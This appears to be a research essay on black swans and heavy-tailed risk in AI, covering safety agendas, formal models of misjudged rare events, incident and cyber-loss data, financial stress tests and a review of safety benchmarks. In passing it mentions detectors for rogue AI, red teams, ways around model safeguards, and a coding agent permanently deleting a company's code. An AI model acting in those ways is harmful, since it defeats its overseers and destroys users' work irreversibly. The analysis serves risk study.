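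The post lists objections to each of its proposals. One is that a detector is useless if it notices a rogue AI too late for anyone to stop it. Another is that more intelligent models will easily spot anomalies. The post replies that even a superintelligence could hardly detect every black swan the moment it began. A third objection draws on the premise about connected systems. The post recommends research on AI systems that cooperate, but concedes that cooperation increases connectivity, which may make failures spread faster and extreme events worse.

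### How the textbook teaches it

Hendrycks has also written an AI safety textbook for students. Its section *Tail Events and Black Swans* starts from the usual definition of risk as probability multiplied by severity. Like Taleb's example of wealth, it shows that one extreme case can change an average. It adds that a small error in a probability can reverse a decision.

Suppose a gamble has a 99.9 per cent chance of winning 15 dollars and a 0.1 per cent chance of losing 10,000. It gains about 5 dollars on average, but if the chance of losing is really 0.3 per cent, it loses about 15. Nobody can estimate the probability of a black swan to within a fraction of a percentage point, so the textbook considers ordinary cost-benefit analysis unsuitable where black swans are possible.

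The textbook also warns against waiting for more evidence, which it calls the delay fallacy. Under heavy tails, most new observations are ordinary and reveal little about the extremes, while the danger continues. In the related preparedness paradox, precautions work, nothing happens, and people conclude that the precautions were a waste. This warning is sound, but a quiet decade is equally consistent with there never having been much danger. Supporters of the precautions therefore need other evidence, such as near misses or failures in places that took none.

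The textbook suggests judging whether a technology might bring extreme events by asking whether it is highly connected, complex and new. AI has all three features, as do many other technologies. These features are a reason to look for heavy tails, but they do not establish that losses from AI are heavy-tailed, let alone that their tail index is near 1.

Nobody can plan a detailed response to an unknown event, so the textbook advises preparing the capacity to organize a response. It recommends research on robustness, as the 2021 agenda did, but much of its advice concerns people and institutions. Organizations can run "what if" exercises and appoint red teams, groups that try to break or misuse a system before others do. They can also limit an AI's access and power, and release new systems slowly. These measures don't require knowing how to train a more robust model.

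### Was COVID-19 a black swan?

The textbook defines a black swan as a tail event that was largely unpredictable to most people. COVID-19 fits this definition, although the textbook acknowledges that epidemiologists had been warning governments for years. Kolt's law review article *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) also uses the pandemic to show the consequences of overlooking black swans. It applies the lesson to AI policy, where the feared harms include automated systems that manipulate public information and destabilize political institutions.

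In The New Yorker's *The Pandemic Isn't a Black Swan* (2020), Taleb complains that "black swan" has become a cliché for any bad surprise. He calls the COVID-19 pandemic a white swan because it was wholly predictable, and he had co-written a paper in January 2020 urging governments to stop the virus early. Kay (2020), an economist, agrees that the pandemic was not a black swan. In a book on uncertainty finished the year before, Kay had told readers to expect an epidemic from a virus that did not yet exist.

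Insurers sold pandemic cover before 2020, which they could hardly have done if nobody had thought of such an event. *The Tao of Taleb*, an ASIS International article for security professionals, reports that the Wimbledon tennis championships had bought pandemic insurance for 17 years at 1.9 million dollars a year. The total cost was about 32 million dollars, and the policy paid out 141 million in 2020.

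Part of the dispute is about what the term "black swan" means. Taleb holds that a black swan depends on the observer, so the pandemic could have been one for a restaurant owner who had never thought about viruses, but not for governments that had received the warnings. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues avoided the problem by calling the pandemic a "long tail event". Taleb could accept that term because he considers epidemics to be among the most heavy-tailed events.

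If COVID-19 was foreseeable, it is good evidence that rare events do great harm and that institutions fail to prepare for them. Taleb said governments and companies had refused to spend pennies and now had to spend trillions. But the pandemic is then poor evidence that people need protection against events they cannot imagine, because experts had already recommended measures that would have given better protection, including stocks of masks and an early response. The same problem applies to the 2008 financial crisis, which a minority of people in finance saw coming.

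### Later agendas and grants

This rationale soon attracted funding from the National Science Foundation, which ran the 20-million-dollar grant programme *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) with the American funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The programme's call opens with a sentence about AI systems growing in size, acquiring new capabilities and entering high-stakes settings, which closely follows the first lines of the 2021 agenda. The foundation asked for systems that are robust to extreme events and resilient to "unknown unknowns", and it criticized evaluation on a fixed test set for giving little assurance in unprecedented conditions. It excluded projects that improve safety mainly by improving ordinary accuracy, as well as defence against attackers, which the 2021 agenda had treated as the other half of robustness.

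Applicants had to state the assumptions about the environment under which their system would be safe and supply rigorous evidence. An unknown unknown may violate those assumptions, so the call relies mainly on monitoring to catch it, including after release. In the first year, 11 projects shared $10.9 million, according to the GRASP Laboratory, a robotics group at the University of Pennsylvania whose members won two of the grants. The last deadline was in January 2024, and the foundation has since archived the call without giving a reason.

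Because some dangerous inputs may appear only after release, *Safety Cases* concludes that developers can't show that every AI system will always behave safely. Rather than trying to train black swans away, it prefers arrangements in which, if one system fails, others contain the failure.

Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, rely heavily on the rationale. They cite the 2021 agenda, criticize one-off tests before release, and want systems to keep improving through controlled exposure to rare events. They also try to prove that black swans are inevitable, which Hendrycks and colleagues had only asserted.

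Their proof, adapted from work by Lee and colleagues, uses a standard model of decisions. The world is in one of several states. At each step, an agent chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to another state with some probability. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value V is the total reward it can expect. The agent plans with a distorted picture of the world, in which it may underestimate how likely or how bad a disaster is. Let π* be the policy that is really best and π† the one that looks best in the distorted picture. The cost of the distortion is

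$$\Delta = V(\pi^*) - V(\pi^\dagger)$$

with both values measured in the real world. Jin and Lee count a large Δ as a black swan. They show that

$$\Delta \ge c - (\delta + \varepsilon)$$

where c is at least zero and no larger than the error in the perceived value of π†, δ is an upper limit on how much better π† looks than π*, and ε is an upper limit on the error in the perceived value of π*. Suppose the agent's chosen policy looks worth 100 but is really worth 20, while the best policy looks worth 90 and is really worth 85. Then c is 80, δ is 10 and ε is 5, and the agent loses 65 by choosing wrongly. More planning within the same picture would not help, because the picture itself is wrong.

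Their theorems rule out such a loss in a world with only two states or a single step. With at least three states and two steps, there is always some distortion that makes a disastrous policy look best. This shows that harmful mistakes are possible, not that people will make them, so "inevitable" is too strong. Jin and Lee also argue that a once-in-a-decade catastrophe is almost certain over a long enough period. An independent 10 per cent chance each year gives a 96 per cent chance of at least one occurrence within 30 years. That is a good reason to prepare, but the calculation also applies to disasters that everyone expects.

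An official American agenda of the same year reaches similar recommendations by a plainer route. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) starts from the fact that most learning methods assume unchanging conditions and break down when conditions change, as they inevitably do. This would be a reason for robustness even if every failure did the same amount of harm. The report then asks for benchmarks that divide a task into scenarios and record how severe the harm could be in each. A model should keep the total risk below a set limit for a whole range of possible probabilities:

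$$\sum_s p_s h_s \le \tau \quad \text{for every } p \text{ in the range}$$

Here p_s is the probability of scenario s, h_s is the harm the model would cause in it, and τ is the limit. Suppose a failure in a flood does 1,000 units of harm and has a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The flood then contributes between 0.1 and 10 units of risk, and the developers must design for 10, but they don't need to know the exact probability. Such a model may be extremely cautious and perform poorly in ordinary conditions, so the National Academies suggest combining robustness with real-time adaptation. They also admit that designers of systems for open environments find it difficult to anticipate what form novelty will take.

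*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common measure of model accuracy, looks to organizations for the source of disasters. It draws on past accidents to list hazards in how people develop and use AI. It argues that risk depends on how a whole system is built, so it rejects older accident models that treat failures as random and recommends concentrating defences where the system's structure makes them most useful. For a developer, this would mean examining who can act on a warning as well as how the model handles strange inputs.

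## Does heavy-tailed risk justify stress-testing models?

Heavy tails are a reason to stress-test models only if harm from AI failures is heavy-tailed and harsher tests reduce the largest harms. There is little direct evidence for the first condition, and Taleb, whose work the agendas cite, rejects most stress testing.

### What could make losses from AI heavy-tailed

Losses are heavy-tailed only if one failure can grow or happen in many places at once. Rare inputs alone are not enough, since a misread stop sign normally causes only one crash.

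The easiest way for this to happen is that many customers use the same model. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), sets out the arithmetic. If a provider covers N customers and each costs m a year on average, it expects to pay Nm. An event that hits the shared model adds about

$$q \times N \times E[L]$$

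where q is the yearly probability of such an event and E[L] is the average loss per customer when it occurs.

Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of a failure that costs the provider 10,000 dollars. If the failures are independent, the provider expects to pay 1 million dollars a year, and in most years the bill will be between 0.8 and 1.2 million. If the only danger is instead a faulty update that hits everyone, also with a 1 per cent chance per year, the expected bill is still 1 million, but the provider pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and 100 million in the other. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, points out that expected losses add up in the same way whether or not the losses are independent, but that dependence matters for everything beyond the average. Strictly, this loss isn't heavy-tailed, since it can't exceed 100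 million, but one event accounts for all of it.

AI agents are prone to failing together. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that three model providers account for more than 80 per cent of deployments. They note that employees can also be tricked, but that agents, unlike employees, can be updated all at the same time.

Irreversible actions can also make a failure more damaging. A wrong answer does little damage if someone notices it in time, but a coding agent may permanently delete a company's code. Trades are hard to undo too. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars when its automated system sent erroneous orders. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* uses this case to illustrate how large a loss could be, rather than how large one typically is.

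Feedback loops are the third mechanism, and the Flash Crash is the standard example. But feedback can also limit damage. When the NotPetya malware spread in 2017, companies it had not yet reached switched off their computers. So we can't infer how heavy the tail is from the presence of feedback alone, and we need data to estimate it.

### What the data show

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analyses the largest relevant collection, 1,498 incidents in the MIT AI Incident Tracker. The tracker rates each incident from 0 to 5 for several kinds of harm. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents are rated 1 and only 10 are rated 5.

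This looks like a heavy tail, but the ratings only rank incidents by severity. If a 5 is five times as bad as a 1, the ten worst incidents caused about 4 per cent of the combined harm of these two groups. If each step on the scale means ten times as much harm, they caused about 99 per cent. The records are compatible with both assumptions, so no one can calculate a tail index from them.

Incidents in such a database are also not a random sample. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), people systematically under-report harms from AI, so a count of incidents is probably a lower bound for most kinds of harm. If small incidents go unreported more often than large ones, which seems likely, the database will make the tail look heavier than it is.

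Trout and colleagues found that their index of incidents roughly doubled each year between 2023 and 2025, while their index of AI use grew by about 350 per cent a year. Incidents per use therefore fell by about 80 per cent over those two years, although the researchers consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. The worst cases became more serious over a similar period. In 2022 the well-known example was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. In 2025 a solar company sued Google over false claims in its AI search feature that had allegedly cost the solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

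They conclude that losses "could become heavy-tailed" if developers and users make little effort to control the worst risks. This is a forecast, and the lead author works for a company that insures AI and so has a stake in the subject. Growth in the largest recorded incident is also weak evidence for the forecast, because the largest of many incidents tends to be larger than the largest of a few, even if the distribution stays the same.

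*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) measured the severity of mistakes rather than the harm they did. Wang put 10,000 questions to each of 21 open-weight models and had other language models score the errors from 0.5, for a slight imprecision, to 4, for a confident fabrication. For 17 models, severe errors were more common than they would be under an exponential distribution. A pure power law was not the best fit for any model, and scores capped at 4 cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense.

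The study is more useful as evidence against relying on error rates. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both made errors in 58.6 per cent of their answers, but Wang estimates that each additional point of severity made errors about 13 times rarer for Ministral and only 4.5 times rarer for DeepSeek. Wang also tried to predict the number of severe errors on hard questions from the small errors on easy ones. The prediction came within a factor of 1.5 for only 4 of the 21 models, and it was too low for the other 17. Testers who see only small errors may therefore underestimate the number of severe ones.

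Cyber losses come closest to what we would like to know, because they include the failure of software that many companies share. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 to identify more than 150 events that each hit at least two organizations. One was the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which is probably a good analogue for a bad update to a widely used AI model. An event with ten times as many victims was about 5.5 times rarer, which corresponds to a tail index of 0.74. (The paper gives 1.74 because it uses the exponent of the density, which is higher by one.)

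If losses followed the same power law without limit, their mean would be infinite. There are several reasons not to take this literally:

- The researchers counted victims, not dollars. If ten times as many victims meant only five times the loss, the tail index for losses would be about 1.06, and the mean would be finite.
- A lognormal distribution and a power law with a cut-off fitted slightly better than the pure power law, though not significantly so.
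- They estimate that an event 100 times as large as the biggest in their data, costing perhaps 200 billion dollars, would occur about once in 206 years. The standard deviation of that estimate is 621 years.

Thefts from decentralized finance, where programs on a blockchain handle people's money, are similarly unequal in size. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) found that fewer than 50 incidents accounted for about 80 per cent of the losses that emergency intervention might have reduced. The paper treats a p-value below 0.001 as confirmation that the losses follow a power law, but in the test it used, a small p-value means that the data fit a power law poorly. It is therefore uncertain which mathematical distribution describes these concentrated losses.

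More data of this kind might not be enough, because attackers choose their targets. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) distinguishes attackers who want money from those who want to do damage. Attackers who want money cause most of the recorded incidents, and they have little reason to destroy the infrastructure they profit from. If destructive attacks make up 1 per cent of cases and each does more harm than any theft, the worst 1 per cent of losses all come from destructive attacks. This follows directly from the assumptions, but it shows why even a long record of cyber incidents may mislead us about the worst ones.

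For AI itself, the loss data needed to estimate heavy-tailed risk are missing. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) says there are no historical data on AI catastrophes from which to estimate how often losses coincide, only analogues such as cloud outages. *Dark Speculation* (2025) considers a standard insurance model in which a random number of events each cause a random loss. Using the model requires knowing the distribution of those losses, and the paper asks what that distribution would look like for a biological weapon made with AI's help.

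Losses from AI are plausibly heavy-tailed, and losses in neighbouring fields are very unequal. But no one has shown that AI losses have a tail index close to 1, where rare events dominate the expected loss. Taleb's precaution of treating them as heavy-tailed anyway may be sensible, but it is not evidence that they are.

### Taleb's objection to stress tests

In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Taleb calls stress testing a "sucker's method" because people usually base it on the past or on a theory that seems to make sense. In the economic data he examined, extreme losses did not predict later ones.

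He later named part of this mistake the Lucretius problem, after the Roman poet who wrote that a fool believes the tallest mountain is the tallest one he has seen. The blog Farnam Street reproduces the passage from Taleb's book *Antifragile*. Risk managers treat the worst recession or interest rate move on record as the worst that can happen. Like the engineer with the levee, they overlook that this event broke the previous record when it occurred. Taleb also cites the Fukushima nuclear plant, whose builders designed it to withstand the worst earthquake in the historical record.

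The problem is more serious when the tail is heavier. Suppose that each year's worst loss is drawn independently from a fixed distribution. After 99 years, the chance that the next year will set a new record is 1 in 100, whatever the distribution, since the largest of 100 draws is equally likely to be any of them. If the distribution is exponential, a new record will on average be about a quarter larger than the old one. If it is a power law, a new record will on average be twice as large as the old one when α is 2, and about seven times as large when α is 1.16. A safety margin of 50 per cent above the worst case on record would usually be enough under the exponential distribution, but often too small under a power law.

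A recent record can be out of date within weeks. The US Federal Reserve tests each year whether large banks could survive a severe recession. According to the American Bankers Association, the Fed's scenario for 2020 had unemployment peaking at 10 per cent and the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility, peaking at 70. In March 2020 the VIX went above 82, and in April unemployment reached 14.7 per cent.

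Taleb instead recommends limiting how much one can lose and building in redundancy, such as spare capacity or money in reserve. Neither requires forecasting the next disaster. He notes that on one day in August 2007, Goldman Sachs had 24 times its usual volume of transactions, and asks whether 29 times would have overwhelmed the system.

A stress test could answer that question. Engineers can increase the load on a copy of the system until it fails, without having to estimate how likely such a load is. If it fails at 26 times the normal volume, the bank can buy more capacity or refuse orders above a safer limit. Hendrycks and colleagues had this use in mind, among others, when they asked for tests that find a system's breaking point. Engineers who add redundancy also need such a test to know how much spare capacity is enough and whether the backup works.

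Taleb accepts the idea behind stress testing. In an interview with Benefits Canada, he said that measuring how things react to random events is much easier than forecasting the events. He had developed a way to measure these reactions but insisted that it was not stress testing.

### A test for accelerating harm

Taleb, Canetti and colleagues (2012), in *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, present their method as an addition to ordinary stress tests. An ordinary test measures how much harm a given shock does, and their method is also used to check whether harm accelerates as the shock grows.

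Let f(s) be the harm at stress level s. The tester measures it at the chosen level and at two others, the same distance d below and above, and calculates

$$H = \frac{f(s+d) + f(s-d)}{2} - f(s)$$

If harm rises in a straight line, H is zero. If it accelerates, H is positive. (The paper mostly measures a bank's capital instead of harm, so there a negative H is the bad sign.)

Imagine two fleets of delivery robots that stop when they lose their connection. An ordinary test disconnects 20 per cent of the robots and measures how many hours of road blockage they cause.

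| Robots cut off | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 hours | 40 hours |
| 20% | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| 30% | 150 hours | 400 hours |
| **H** | **0** | **120** |

The two fleets score the same on the ordinary test, and Fleet B does slightly better in a mild outage. But in Fleet B, stopped robots start to block others once there are enough of them. H also measures the expected harm added by not knowing how bad an outage will be. If the next outage is equally likely to cut off 10 or 30 per cent of the robots, the expected harm is 100 hours for Fleet A and 220 for Fleet B, and the difference of 120 hours comes from that uncertainty.

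Taleb and colleagues argue that H is more reliable than the harm estimates. They compare it to a bad tape measure, which gives the wrong height for a child but still shows whether the child is growing. If the testers of Fleet B always recorded only half of the blocked hours, H would be 60 instead of 120 but still positive.

A test of the method on 12 large American banks used a simulated recession. One bank's capital ratio (its cushion against losses) fell to 1.639 per cent. With slightly better economic growth it was 2.835 per cent, and with slightly worse growth 0.373 per cent. The fragility measure, H, is the average of the last two figures minus the first, (2.835 + 0.373)/2 − 1.639, or −0.035 percentage points, which means that losses accelerated very slightly as growth worsened. Another bank, Bank 3, ranked only seventh of the 12 by capital lost in the ordinary test. But when credit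 growth, credit losses and income all became considerably worse at the same time, it lost a further 19.5 points of capital, while an equally large improvement restored only 6.2. This made it the second most fragile bank by this measure. The banks are anonymous, so readers cannot check whether the fragile ones later got into trouble.

Harm often grows faster than the size of the action that causes it. When the French bank Société Générale discovered a trader's unauthorized positions in January 2008, it sold about 70 billion dollars of stock index futures in three days, and its own sales pushed prices down. Ten sales of 7 billion each, spread over weeks or months, would have cost far less in total. Many copies of a model acting at once could have a similar effect.

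There is also a mathematical connection between acceleration and heavy tails. Suppose that the shocks X follow a power law with tail index α, and that a shock of size X causes a loss of Xᵏ. Then

$$P(X^k > x) = P(X > x^{1/k}) \approx C\,x^{-\alpha/k}$$

so the losses have a tail index of α/k. If α is 3 and harm is proportional to the shock, the worst one in 10,000 losses accounts for about 0.2 per cent of the expected loss. If harm grows with the power of 2.5 instead, the tail index drops to 1.2 and the share rises to 22 per cent, although the shocks are exactly the same. A developer can't do much about α, which depends on the world outside. But k is partly a property of the system, and developers can measure it over some range and try to reduce it.

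The method's results hold only under certain conditions, for instance that the errors of the tester's model all point in the same direction. The method also examines only a small range. If Fleet B breaks down completely when half its robots lose their connection, a test between 10 and 30 per cent may not show how bad that will be. Taleb and colleagues suggest repeating the test at other levels, but they admit there is no obvious point to stop. The tester also still has to decide what to vary.

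### What the Federal Reserve's tests missed

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023. It had bought large amounts of long-term bonds when interest rates were low, and the bonds lost value when rates rose. After the bank sold some of them at a loss, its depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

The Federal Reserve's *2022 Stress Test Scenarios* (2022) describe nearly the opposite situation. In the severe scenario, unemployment rises to 10 per cent, share prices fall by 55 per cent and inflation drops from 8.25 to about 1.25 per cent. The three-month interest rate stays near zero throughout, and the ten-year rate falls from about 1.5 to 0.75 per cent. Rates rise in the baseline scenario, which follows ordinary forecasts, and in a separate shock for banks with large trading operations. But the three-month rate in the baseline reaches only 1.5 per cent by early 2025, and the actual rate was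 already above 4.5 per cent when Silicon Valley Bank failed.

A ten-year bond with a face value of 100 dollars that pays 1.5 per cent a year is worth about 107 dollars if the market rate falls to 0.75 per cent. If the rate rises to 4 per cent, roughly where it stood in early March 2023, the bond is worth about 80 dollars. The severe scenario, in which rates fell, would therefore have increased the value of the assets whose losses caused the bank to fail.

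According to CU Times (2023), the scenarios had almost always combined a recession with falling inflation and falling short-term rates, except in 2013 and 2015. Recessions often look like this, so the case fits Taleb's complaint about tests based on the past or on a theory that makes sense. But rising rates were easy to imagine, since the Federal Reserve's own baseline included them.

The bank-by-bank results in the Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test 2022* (2022) do not include Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank or First Republic, which all failed in spring 2023. The test used the wrong scenario for this danger, and the banks most affected did not take it. A better scenario alone would not have tested them, and including them in the existing test might only have given false reassurance.

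A scenario with only rising rates would not have been enough either, because the danger came from falling bond prices combined with depositors who could leave quickly. Rising rates often help banks, which can charge more for loans. In testimony to Congress, Feldberg (2024) asked for tests that cover both interest rates and how a bank's funding affects its solvency. Other central banks already used more varied scenarios, and in 2024 the European Central Bank was examining the effects of a cyberattack. The Federal Reserve added exploratory scenarios the same year.

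The acceleration test would have helped only if someone had applied it to the right variables. In the 2012 paper, Taleb and colleagues varied economic growth, credit and income, but not interest rates or the speed of withdrawals. A tester who had varied interest rates in both directions would probably have noticed that some banks had a problem, without predicting when rates would rise, but someone would still have had to act on the result. People still dispute why supervisors were slow to act on Silicon Valley Bank. An earlier Federal Reserve report blamed the lighter rules for smaller banks, but ABA Banking Journal reported in September 2026 that an independent review had found otherwise.

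### Stress-testing the deployment, not just the model

The argument for stress tests is stronger without the claim that AI losses are known to be heavy-tailed. It is enough that harm might accelerate as stress increases and that a single failure might affect many users. Developers can check the first, and they can often work out the second from how they have deployed the model. A test is then worthwhile if the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the expense of running it, which can be true even if losses are thin-tailed.

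Heavy-tailed risk calls for different tests from the ones most robustness researchers run. Showing a model thousands of strange stop signs reveals how often one copy makes a mistake, but not what happens when an update breaks every copy, requests for human help arrive all at once, or an agent deletes something that nobody can restore. Training on unusual inputs may make such events less likely, but it does not reduce the harm when they occur. Testers therefore need to stress the whole deployment, including the people and the backup systems, and increase the stress in steps until they see where the harm begins to accelerate.

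They should also be careful about how they use the results. Trout and colleagues want insurers to develop AI disaster scenarios with estimates of the loss to expect once in 100 or 250 years. These estimates would help set prices, but with the present data they would be mostly guesswork. *R-BED* takes the more defensible position that, without a credible distribution of losses, one should report the stress scenarios and not invent a figure for the tail. For now, a developer who finds that harm accelerates once 20 per cent of a fleet loses its connection has a good reason to keep outages below that level, but no basis for saying how often larger outages will occur.

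## Can a benchmark contain an event nobody foresaw?

A benchmark can only include events that someone has thought of, so if a black swan is an event that nobody expected, a benchmark of black swans looks like a contradiction. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing companies' AI systems, says that some failures will appear in no test suite because nobody thought to test for them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also says that no one can anticipate every future failure by testing before release. This complicates the 2021 agenda's proposal to prepare models for black swans with harsher benchmarks.

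Taleb adds in *On the Plumage of Birds* that expecting a disaster can prevent it. If people had thought the attacks of 11 September 2001 likely, airlines would have locked their cockpit doors and the attacks would not have happened, though something else might have. He also warns against learning too precisely from the last disaster. After the First World War, France built the Maginot Line along the route of the earlier German invasion, and Hitler's army went around it. A developer who trains a model only on last year's failures may likewise leave it unprepared for different ones.

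A test made of familiar situations can reveal a failure that nobody foresaw, because people can think of a situation without knowing how a system will fail in it. Koopman's team found such a failure with people in yellow clothing. The objection also doesn't specify who must have failed to foresee the event.

### Whose foresight?

In *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment*, the risk researcher Terje Aven (2015) distinguishes three kinds of black swans: events that nobody knows about, events that others know about but we do not, and events that we know about but consider too improbable to happen. For testing, it matters whether an event is new to the model, to its developer or to everyone.

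Events that are new to a model are easy to find. A question about the San Francisco blackout of December 2025 is new to any language model trained before then, although anyone who read the news could write it. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), some benchmarks keep adding current material from news sites and forums. This also makes it less likely that a model has already seen the test questions in training. The advantage is temporary, because developers will train later models on the same news. A new event may also be of a familiar kind, and a model trained on reports of a hundred other blackouts may handle this one easily.

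An event can also be new to the developer but familiar to someone else. Lee and colleagues describe a fatal accident during a space suit test in 1961. Victor Prather and another pilot rose to 113,720 feet (nearly 35 kilometres) in a balloon, the suit worked, and they came down in the sea as planned. Prather opened his helmet's faceplate to breathe fresh air, slipped into the water while attaching himself to a rescue line, and drowned when the suit filled. The planners had considered the faceplate an extremely minor detail. Someone with sea rescue experience could probably have corrected them and written the missing test, which was to put the suit in water with the faceplate open.

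For an AI system, the equivalent is a test written by outsiders who know things the developer does not. A hospital's night nurses, for example, may know which instructions people misread at four in the morning. The outsiders should keep their test secret, because a developer who sees the questions can prepare the model for those questions alone. Secrecy also helps against attackers, who can learn from a public benchmark which attacks a developer has probably prepared for. Taleb points out that knowing about a target's weakness may be useless if the enemy knows that you know. But a secret test loses much of its value once the developer learns what went wrong, and it covers only what the outsiders can think of.

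Nobody can list an event that is new to everyone. Before Europeans reached Australia, they had no reason to include a black swan in a test of bird knowledge. Black swans were new only to the Old World, since people in Australia had always known about them. Examples of unforeseen events have to come from the past, because anyone who named a current one would have foreseen it.

### Black swans as misjudged risks

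Lee and colleagues define black swans in a way that avoids the contradiction. Their black swan is a combination of a state and an action whose probability and reward people misjudge, so it can be on the list of possibilities without anyone taking it seriously. They assume an unchanging environment and use the same standard model of decisions as Jin and Lee's later proof, with three versions of the world:

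- In the real world, each combination of a state s and an action a has a true reward R(s,a) and a true probability P(s,a) of occurring under the agent's policy.
- In the perceived world, the states and actions are the same, but people see distorted rewards R†(s,a) and distorted probabilities P†(s,a).
- In the estimated world, the rewards and probabilities are those that an agent has worked out from its data, which human perception has already distorted.

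In simplified form, a harmful combination is a black swan if

$$R(s,a) - R^\dagger(s,a) < -C \quad\text{and}\quad P^\dagger(s,a) = 0 < P(s,a) < \varepsilon$$

where C is a large number and ε a small one. The outcome is much worse than people believe, and they consider it impossible although it has a small chance of happening. In Prather's case, the state is being in the water and the action is having the faceplate open. Suppose that the true reward is −1,000 but the planners put it at −10, and that the true probability is 1 in 500 but they put it at zero. With C = 500 and ε = 0.01, the combination is a black swan.

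Lee and colleagues show that as the agent collects more data, the estimated world approaches the perceived world, but the perceived world can still differ from the real one. Benchmarks have the same problem. A team that considers an event impossible will leave it out of a test with 1,000 cases, and probably out of one with a million.

They also give a lower bound on the gap between a policy's perceived and real value. If losses can be as large as R_max, and black swans are among the losses larger than R_bs, the bound is above zero only when R_bs is less than half of R_max. It therefore does not guarantee any gap when people misjudge only the most extreme losses, which matter most under a heavy tail.

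Another theorem concerns the hitting time, the number of steps an agent takes before it encounters a black swan. Lee and colleagues want to know this in order to decide how often people should correct their perceptions. They state that the agent will meet a black swan with a probability of at least δ if it takes t steps, where

$$t \ge \frac{\log(\delta/p_{\min})}{\log(1-p_{\max})} + 1$$

and p_min and p_max are the lowest and highest values that the probability of a black swan at each step can have. This is wrong. The logarithm of 1 − p_max is negative, and dividing by a negative number reverses an inequality, which the proof overlooks. The proof also uses the probability that the first encounter happens exactly at step t, when it needs the probability that it happens by step t. If p_min and p_max are both 1 in 10,000 and δ is 0.5, the right-hand side is about −85,000. A single step would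 then give an even chance of meeting a one-in-10,000 event.

The correct result is simple if the steps are independent and each has the same probability p:

$$1-(1-p)^t \ge \delta \quad\text{when}\quad t \ge \frac{\ln(1-\delta)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For p = 1 in 10,000, the event has an even chance of occurring at least once in about 6,900 steps and a 95 per cent chance in about 30,000. The second figure is the rule of three solved for the number of steps, 3/p. The practical advice of Lee and colleagues still holds after the correction, since more frequent black swans still call for more frequent revision of people's beliefs.

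The larger weakness is that their list of states is complete from the start. If a person cannot perceive some state, Lee and colleagues add it to that person's list with a probability of zero. This is convenient for the mathematics, but it treats someone who never thought of an event like someone who considered it and ruled it out. Only a person who has considered an open faceplate has an estimate to correct by looking at the evidence again. The formalism is therefore a good description of Aven's events that people judge too improbable to happen, but a poor description of unknown unknowns.

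Lee and colleagues treat perception as separate from the world, which doesn't suit their main example. They argue that in the 72 hours before Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in 2008, nothing changed except investors' perception of the bank. But a bank depends on its investors' confidence, so a change in their perception changes its real chances of survival. The attacks of 2001 raise the same difficulty, since Taleb says they succeeded only because people did not expect them. Lee and colleagues also write that the bankruptcy came without any precursor, whereas GARP, an association of risk managers, notes that people largely ignored warnings of the financial crisis.

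People sometimes give rare losses too much weight. In an example from the same paper, most people would pay a premium of 15 to insure against a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000, although the expected loss is only 10. Lee and colleagues, however, define a black swan as a rare loss to which people give no weight at all. Both mistakes are common, so a developer would need to find out which one applies.

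### What 210 safety benchmarks test

Yu and colleagues' review of 210 AI safety benchmarks is the best available evidence on what benchmarks leave out. They sorted the benchmarks with a matrix named after Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary who spoke of "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns" in 2002. They adapted his categories by asking whether people are aware of a risk and whether they understand it. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) consider Rumsfeld's categories more fundamental than the black swan.

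| Category | Aware? | Understood? | Benchmarks | Example of what they test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Yes | Yes | 170 (81%) | Toxic language, using established prompts |
| Known unknowns | Yes | No | 33 (16%) | New ways around a model's safeguards |
| Unknown knowns | No | Yes | 5 (2%) | Distribution shift |
| Unknown unknowns | No | No | 2 (1%) | Unexpected behaviour when several models interact |

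Machine learning researchers have studied distribution shift for years, and to a robustness researcher it is a known known. Yu and colleagues call it an unknown known because the people who design safety benchmarks rarely apply that research, so they overlook a danger that other researchers understand well. An exception is CARNOVEL, a driving benchmark that treats failure in unfamiliar scenes as a safety problem and not just as a loss of performance.

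The reviewers' search may have made this category look smaller than it is. They looked for papers that mentioned "benchmark" together with a word such as "safety", "fairness", "privacy" or "adversarial", but they did not search for "robustness" or "distribution shift". They could easily have missed a benchmark for distribution shift whose title and abstract did not mention safety. The five benchmarks are therefore evidence about work that presents itself as safety research, not about how much testing for distribution shift exists.

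Two of the reviewers first coded ten items and discussed every difference to check that they agreed on the categories. The team then revised its rules and divided the benchmarks among all the authors. A second author checked each assignment, and they settled disagreements by discussion. They stopped at 210 benchmarks because they had seen no important new patterns after the first 160. The procedure is reasonable, but their description of it omits how often two coders agreed, even though they recommend in their own checklist that benchmark designers report this figure. A checker who has seen the first coder's answer may also be more inclined to accept it.

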